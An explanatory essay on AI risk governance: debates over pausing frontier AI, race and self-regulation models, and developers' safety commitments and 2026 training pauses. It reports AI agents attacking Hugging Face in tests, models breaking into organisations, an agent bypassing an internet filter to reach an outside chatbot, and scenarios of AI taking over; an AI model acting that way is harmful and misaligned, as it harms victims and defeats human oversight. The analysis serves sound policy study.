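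Nobody can prove whether a safety method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Amodei compares AI with aircraft and drugs, and a drug company has to show that its own product is safe before selling it. It can't rely on the fact that careful manufacturers generally run small risks. The Statement applies the same rule earlier, to development rather than sale.

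### A pause that binds every country

Amodei's first reason for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This reason would no longer apply if every country stopped and could verify that the others had stopped.

His second reason, the benefits of AI, would still apply. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and a pause would mean more deaths like that one. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year pause would lead to at most about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If research during that year lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Weighing the benefits against the risk therefore requires an estimate of how much safer a year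 would make AI. The Statement would also allow medical AI that falls short of superintelligence, so it would delay only the cures that require superintelligence.

Amodei's other argument for slowing down also gives some support to a longer halt. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, researchers could spend years studying them without anyone training a stronger one. He could answer that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones, just as the models of 2023 taught researchers little about today's. But that answer is very close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking nobody should build a superintelligence.

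Anthropic has been more open to a global pause than Amodei's wording suggests. In June 2026 the company wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development (reproduced in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). According to a summary from Fudan University, the conditions are that well-resourced labs in several countries stop together and that others can verify it. So Amodei seems to object mainly to a pause that leaves somebody out. His reply does not show that a pause binding everyone would be undesirable, though he may be right that governments won't agree to one.

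Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

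### How much time pacing would buy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the driver has to stop, and he revises Amodei's figure to 85 because of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Even if six generations of models separated the present from the point of greatest danger, six such waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

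Lifland's group expects an even smaller effect, presumably because developers can keep working with their older models during each wait. In its median forecast, 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continues. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but the delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

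### Whether one lab should stop alone

Supporters of a global pause disagree about what a worried lab should do in the meantime. The writer Scott Alexander favours a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply by Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks the global pause will probably never happen, and that humanity's chances will then depend on having people who care about alignment inside the leading companies. If those people all quit, he argues, others will build the same systems with less care. Mowshowitz responds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and that public resignations do raise the alarm.

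Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends a middle course. One lab would stop its capability research, on terms that suited its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other lab followed, it would start again. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this plan because the careful people keep their jobs and the company loses a limited amount of time. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause only if its rivals do. To keep that promise, its managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

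### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take decades to do so. It takes that long because somebody has to build products with a new method, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Hospitals will be slower still to let an AI prescribe drugs, because its mistakes could kill patients.

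Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A model may be very capable at chemistry and still have no permission to order chemicals. People decide what permissions to give it, and can use audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous machinery.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that restrict who may build powerful AI, such as licences for developers. They argue that these rules become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they make society dependent on a few models, so one flaw can harm everybody at once. They prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences for whatever an attacker would target. For example, a model that writes a polite email to an accountant can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but her email filter can check where the message came from, and her bank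 can hold a suspicious payment.

The attack on Hugging Face fits part of this account. The DT Next opinion piece *AI hype* blames the incident on a "gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI, whose models were simply solving the test they had been set. It argues that talk of rogue agents excuses the engineers. Better monitoring might well have prevented the attack, since OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks.

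However, slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents ran inside OpenAI's own tests, before any hospital or factory had to decide whether to trust them. A developer can also use a new model to help build the next one as soon as it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the wider economy than for the labs, where Amodei and Yudkowsky expect the danger to start.

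### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence however large they become. One of his arguments is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

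P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be right 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. But the formula holds only if models never correct their mistakes, and current models often do. If a model corrected 99 of every 100 errors, the 1,000-token answer would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days, so this argument is now weak.

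LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text, and much of what the child learns, such as how objects fall, hardly appears in writing. He wants AI to use video and other sensory data to learn to predict the results of its own actions, and has founded a company to build such systems. The recent breakthroughs in mathematics don't refute his argument, because mathematics needs no contact with the physical world. A language model that learned an unfamiliar manual job as fast as a teenager learns to drive would be strong evidence against it.

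Even if LeCun is right, language models could still do great harm, because some harmful tasks, such as running a botnet, don't require an understanding of how objects fall. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would also apply to the systems LeCun hopes to build, if developers trained them without understanding the result. LeCun answers that engineers could build fixed objectives and guardrails into these systems, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a system as capable as a human.

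### How far AI can speed up its own development

Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified model shows what this means. Suppose that every unit of progress made by people lets AI add *r* units, each of which lets it add *r* more. The total is

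1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum grows without limit. Naam's estimate would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster than it would be without the feedback.

Naam, writing in September, admitted he could be wrong and asked for better data. In November METR published a study of Anthropic, which Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, discusses in *Iron Makes Iron*. The study found that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic also told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If the feedback accounted for the whole doubling, *r* would be about 0.5 in the simplified model, well above Naam's estimate but still too low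 for a runaway. Critics of the study replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its capabilities, which could explain much of the gain. They also complained that the company had removed a lot of data from the public version.

Ball thinks the fear of recursive self-improvement has become oversimplified and could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. But like Amodei, he would support laws that keep humans in actual control of AI development. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's post, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people in most respects soon even without runaway self-improvement.

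### From superintelligence to extinction

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, assumes that superintelligence is possible but disputes that it would wipe out humanity. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios explain the computer science at length but the killing in only two or three vague paragraphs. He focuses on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Lifland's group in which an AI kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. He argues that the cleverer player always wins at chess, but that building an industrial civilisation also requires hauling huge amounts of material around the world, and that preparing a simultaneous global attack without detection may be impossible.

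This is a good reason to doubt the date but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since an AI could wait while people built the factories for it, and an engineered virus would require transporting little material. Kaveh does not oppose studying AI better before developing it much further.

### What the two sides have agreed would count

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Lifland and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence, able to do what people can do, in the near future. They also expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, so high scores in 2026 do little to show which side is right. In their own essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events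 such as elections, a more specific claim that anyone can check.

Both groups of authors thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and wanted governments to watch for one. The signs would appear first inside a lab, in how much of the research its models did and how quickly each new model followed the last. METR's study is an early attempt to measure these signs from outside, and it depended on Anthropic's permission.

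## When an industry's limits on itself hold

Anthropic could have turned METR away without legal penalty. Any limit that a company sets on itself is just as easy to drop unless dropping it would hurt the company. The nuclear industry adopted such limits after a disaster in 1979, and the chemical industry did so after one in 1984, with very different results. A simple model of why careful companies rush helps to explain the difference.

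### Why firms that prefer caution may still rush

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The table shows what each would earn, in billions of dollars.

| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

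Both firms would rather be cautious together and earn 3 than rush together and earn 2. But if Firm B is cautious, Firm A earns 5 by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If Firm B rushes, Firm A earns 2 by rushing and 1 by being cautious. Firm A therefore does better by rushing whatever Firm B does. The same is true of Firm B, so both rush. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each firm gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

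Now suppose that inspectors catch a firm that rushes with probability *q* and impose a penalty of 3, so the expected penalty is 3*q*. Against a cautious rival, a firm that rushes expects to earn 5 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it would earn from caution only if *q* is above 2/3. Against a rival that rushes, it expects 2 − 3*q*, which is less than the 1 it would earn from caution if *q* is above 1/3. So caution is each firm's best choice, whatever the other does, only if *q* exceeds 2/3. If inspectors caught half the offenders, a firm that rushed against a cautious rival would still expect to earn 3.5, so neither firm could trust the other to stay cautious.

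In this game, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, *q*, has to exceed 2, so verification matters as much as the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 6 would lower the necessary *q* to 1/3. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, and no penalty works if nobody can tell who rushed.

Firms that compete repeatedly can also punish each other. If Firm A breaks a deal and Firm B responds by rushing in every later round, Firm A gains 2 once and loses 1 in each round after that. Cheating leaves Firm A worse off if it expects more than two further rounds, but again Firm B has to find out that Firm A cheated. And a developer that expects its next model to put it far ahead for good may think the current round is the last one that matters.

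### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the whole race to powerful AI as one such round. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

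A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The three researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

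*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. The researchers derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these risks:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
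| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These results show how the risk depends on the number of teams, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers. Adding teams generally raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the disaster it would cause if it did. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

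The risk is higher when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell when a gamble would be worthwhile.

This need not contradict the two-firm game, in which inspection makes firms safer, because the inspectors in that game reveal how careful a firm is but not how capable it is. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a lab follows its safety rules without telling rivals how good its new model is. This is difficult in practice because a report on how a model could be misused also describes its abilities.

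Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real teams are uncertain about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time. Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, so it leaves out accidents like July's, which happen during the race. It also has no regulator, though a commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, proposed adding one. The discussion also raised the possibility that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world, in which case caution would sometimes help a team win.

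### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on something like this, because it assumes that recruits and customers reward caution. In the two-firm game, suppose a lone rusher loses recruits and customers worth 1. It still rushes, because it earns 4 instead of the 3 it would earn by holding back. Without any other penalty, the loss would have to exceed 2 to stop it. But a loss of 1 would make inspection easier, since inspectors would have to catch only a third of offenders instead of two-thirds.

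Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice. Once a few of them had told other companies this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralised.

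He may be right, since leading researchers are scarce and labs compete hard for them. But he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and becoming interested in a practice is much easier than adopting it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a better example, though recruits may not have influenced it. The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see. Recruits can compare companies' published policies, but they can't easily find out which company cuts testing short when a deadline approaches. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", which is one reason he wants a law as well.

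### The chemical industry's experiment with reputation

The American chemical industry had a strong reason to protect its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to join. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

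Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistently ignoring the codes, but it had never done so.

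To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used a federal register to which factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, but also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990, firms outside the programme sped up their annual emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors. That second difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they conclude only that the programme failed to make members improve faster, not that it made them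 worse.

They attribute this to the programme acting as a "smoke screen". When clean and dirty firms belong to the same scheme, outsiders have more trouble telling them apart, so the dirty firms face less pressure to improve. The same could happen in AI if every developer signed the same pledge and nobody checked who was keeping it.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms did, and emissions are only one of the things the codes covered. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticise its production data and how it accounted for firms choosing whether to join. They tried to correct for that choice, partly by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable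 plants outside the programme. In some of their calculations, members' toxic air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7 to 9 per cent compared with non-members', enough to cancel out about a year of the industry's normal progress.

Reputation may still have some effect despite these two results. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that total toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied, and that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Because factories had to publish their emissions, neighbours and campaigners could see which factories to complain about. In the same article, an industry representative replied that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. The two studies don't test that later version.

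### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes how INPO helped transform an industry in which utilities had mostly kept to themselves. He calls the utilities hostages because a serious accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

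The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO and described how INPO's inspections worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the plant. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility being inspected. The team checked equipment and records and watched staff handle simulated emergencies.

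INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president read out every grade to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades brought a financial penalty as well as embarrassment, because the utilities' mutual insurer charged better-graded plants less. The insurer also required any utility that left INPO to arrange equivalent oversight, and none ever left. Reddy notes in a blog post on AI liability that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, gives each operator a direct stake in the others' safety by requiring all of them to contribute if the cost of a major accident anywhere exceeds the private insurance cover.

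The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant, and INPO told it about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and INPO criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

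In terms of the two-firm game, frequent expert inspections made *q* high, while insurers and the NRC made the penalty large. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, also credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

The industry's record did improve. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that plant performance rose from 63 to 92 per cent of capacity. Ellis used to run INPO and is not a neutral judge, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Separating INPO's effect from the regulator's is harder than it was with Responsible Care, because every nuclear utility joined INPO and researchers have no non-members for comparison.

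The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had needlessly given in to industry pressure. A private inspectorate is much less useful if the regulator behind it won't act.

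### What frontier AI lacks

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to judge a company fairly and knowledgeable enough to understand what it is doing. Few such outsiders can penalize American AI developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists some existing checks, including federal testing before release and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the federal tests are voluntary, and neither California, New York nor an embedded evaluator can close a lab as the NRC could close Peach Bottom. No law makes Google share the cost of an accident at OpenAI, either.

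Congress could create some of these penalties fairly quickly, for instance by passing the FRONTIER Act or requiring developers to insure one another. Giving outsiders the knowledge they need would take longer. Reactor operators used largely identical technology and, according to Ellis, had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from one plant could recognise a fault at another. AI developers guard their training methods, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this secrecy makes their safety claims difficult or impossible to check. Even with full access, inspectors would lack an agreed test for loss of control.

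AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities sold electricity in their own regions, so one that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighbour. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, who can switch within days. A developer therefore has more to lose by being cautious than a utility had, and the AI industry's limits on itself would need larger penalties for rushing or more reliable inspections to hold.

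The utilities also believed that one company's accident would ruin them all. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," an executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). They had good reason to believe this, because American utilities cancelled 97 planned nuclear plants. AI developers share this danger only in part, because a catastrophe would probably bring severe limits on all of them, but a smaller failure at one company may send its customers to another. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release advanced models.

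Frontier AI does have one advantage, its small number of developers. Five companies can agree on a standard more easily than 26, and each will notice if another leaves. But the agreement would have to include newcomers and foreign companies, and INPO is struggling to recruit even domestic newcomers. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Companies that have never run a reactor have less to lose from an accident at another company's plant.

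The developers also have plenty of money and expertise. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, about ten times what the federal AI testing centre now receives. INPO matched industry salaries so that it could hire people who knew how to run a plant. An AI inspectorate with that budget would cost each of five developers about $20 million a year. Simpson, Ortega and Trager studied safety consortia in aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and think similar bodies could make good use of AI companies' expertise. RAND outlines one possibility, an industry-led consortium that would certify which developers have adequate security.

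An AI standards body would have to keep out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute both set safety standards for offshore drilling and lobbied against stricter regulation. An industry representative told the national commission on the BP oil spill that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. Federal officials had copied many of those standards into law, and the rules in force when BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010 had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that sealed a well. An AI standards body that also lobbied for the industry would have the same reason to choose limits its members already met.

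Even a well-designed industry body needs time to earn companies' respect. INPO had existed for just over eight years when the executives at Peach Bottom lost their jobs, and the National Commission treats that as the moment the industry learned how much power INPO had. Amodei's worst fears about AI agents concern the next six to twelve months, so an AI inspectorate could not wait that long and would probably need legal powers from the start.

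## What AI companies have promised and what they have done

Frontier developers have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for weaknesses before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish what the models could and could not do. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

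In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into criteria and scored 16 companies on them. As outsiders, they could check only what the companies had made public, so they gave credit where that material showed a criterion had been met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

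The study measures only public disclosure. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security, and publishing the details would help attackers. A company can also publish a good policy and neglect it. The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no comparison group like the chemical firms that stayed outside Responsible Care. OpenAI might well have tested its models for weaknesses without promising to.

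In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a more demanding promise. Each would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and publish its plan for staying below that level before the next summit, in February 2025. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Most of the leading developers signed this commitment to a conditional pause. But each company chooses its own level and judges whether its models have reached it. Some were also slow to write their plans. Musk's xAI had only a draft at the deadline and did not finish it until August 2025.

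The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than these promises. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The grades depend partly on judgement, and the Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that the low mark on existential safety was fair.

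### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability, much as laboratories match precautions to the germs they handle. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay deployment if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards, for as long as it took the safeguards to catch up.

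Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If it has that lead, it is to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. A company two months ahead would therefore have to delay for about two months at most, even if the problem would take a year to solve.

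The old pledge also had an exception. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic can now use the exception if a rival is close behind, even if that rival is not behaving dangerously.

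Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace, and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also thought no company could meet some of the strictest requirements, such as security against the best-resourced governments, without help. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

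Critics replied that a pledge to pause is needed only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic dropped its pledge just as that time approached. The newsletter Transformer ran the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which contains no exception for a company whose rivals are close, although Anthropic could still formally comply because it decides which risks are intolerable.

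A published framework can be useful even if it has loopholes. If most developers adopt a practice, legislators can require it with less fear that it is unworkable. But laws that hold companies to their own plans, such as California's, give companies a reason to promise less.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever its rivals did. Under the revised framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with comparably dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger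 than the rival's.

OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous system is available without safeguards, criminals will use it, so restricting OpenAI's own model prevents little harm. This argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker for loss of control, because a second misaligned model adds to the danger even if the first is already out of control. Critics also warned that standards could fall step by step, as each developer cited a less careful one to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI would judge for itself whether its conditions had been met, though its promise to announce any change would at least let others object.

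The requirement to confirm what a rival has done may be harder to meet than it looks, since OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how careful other labs are. Better inspection would provide that information, but it could make OpenAI either more cautious or less. OpenAI would lose its excuse to relax if inspectors found that a rival was careful, but if they found carelessness, it could use their report as the evidence it needed to do so.

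### The pauses of 2026 and a model held back

Both companies nevertheless stopped valuable work in 2026 when no law required them to. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well.

| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest planned run held until 28 August | Lost training time | Its own staff |
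| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning and cyber evaluations, summer | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training | Lost training time | Its own staff, and outside testers for their own work |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, September | An agent's escape from internet controls | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | A "real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | Its own staff |
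| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | No new date given with the announcement | Sales of the new model | Anyone, for the release itself |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | No particular incident | At least six weeks | Part of a lead of a few months | Its own staff, and perhaps METR |

OpenAI announced its August pause on the 18th and described it in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Nolan noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic was the second leading lab to disclose such a pause. Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own tests of them. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also suspended some reinforcement learning and had resumed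 most of it by 1 September.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic explained why cyber evaluations are especially risky. Evaluators need models with some safeguards reduced, because otherwise they would learn only that the model refuses to hack. The tests also reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Even if the chance of a model breaking out of the test environment were one in ten thousand per run, 50,000 runs would produce about five break-outs. Anthropic therefore set new rules for outside partners who run such tests in their own environments.

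OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

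OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Although customers can see that a model is not on sale, they can't see whether OpenAI's staff are using it to write code or run experiments. Amodei worries most about this internal use. Anthropic has also pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models, VandeHei and Allen report.

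These pauses count against the simplest version of the two-firm game, in which a developer rushes no matter what its rival does. But four of the five followed misbehaviour that the company had already discovered, and two of those four came soon after widely reported break-ins. A company in that position may lose more by carrying on than by stopping for a fortnight. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will stop to repair a known fault, but weaker evidence that they would stop while rivals were catching up because of a danger they could only predict.

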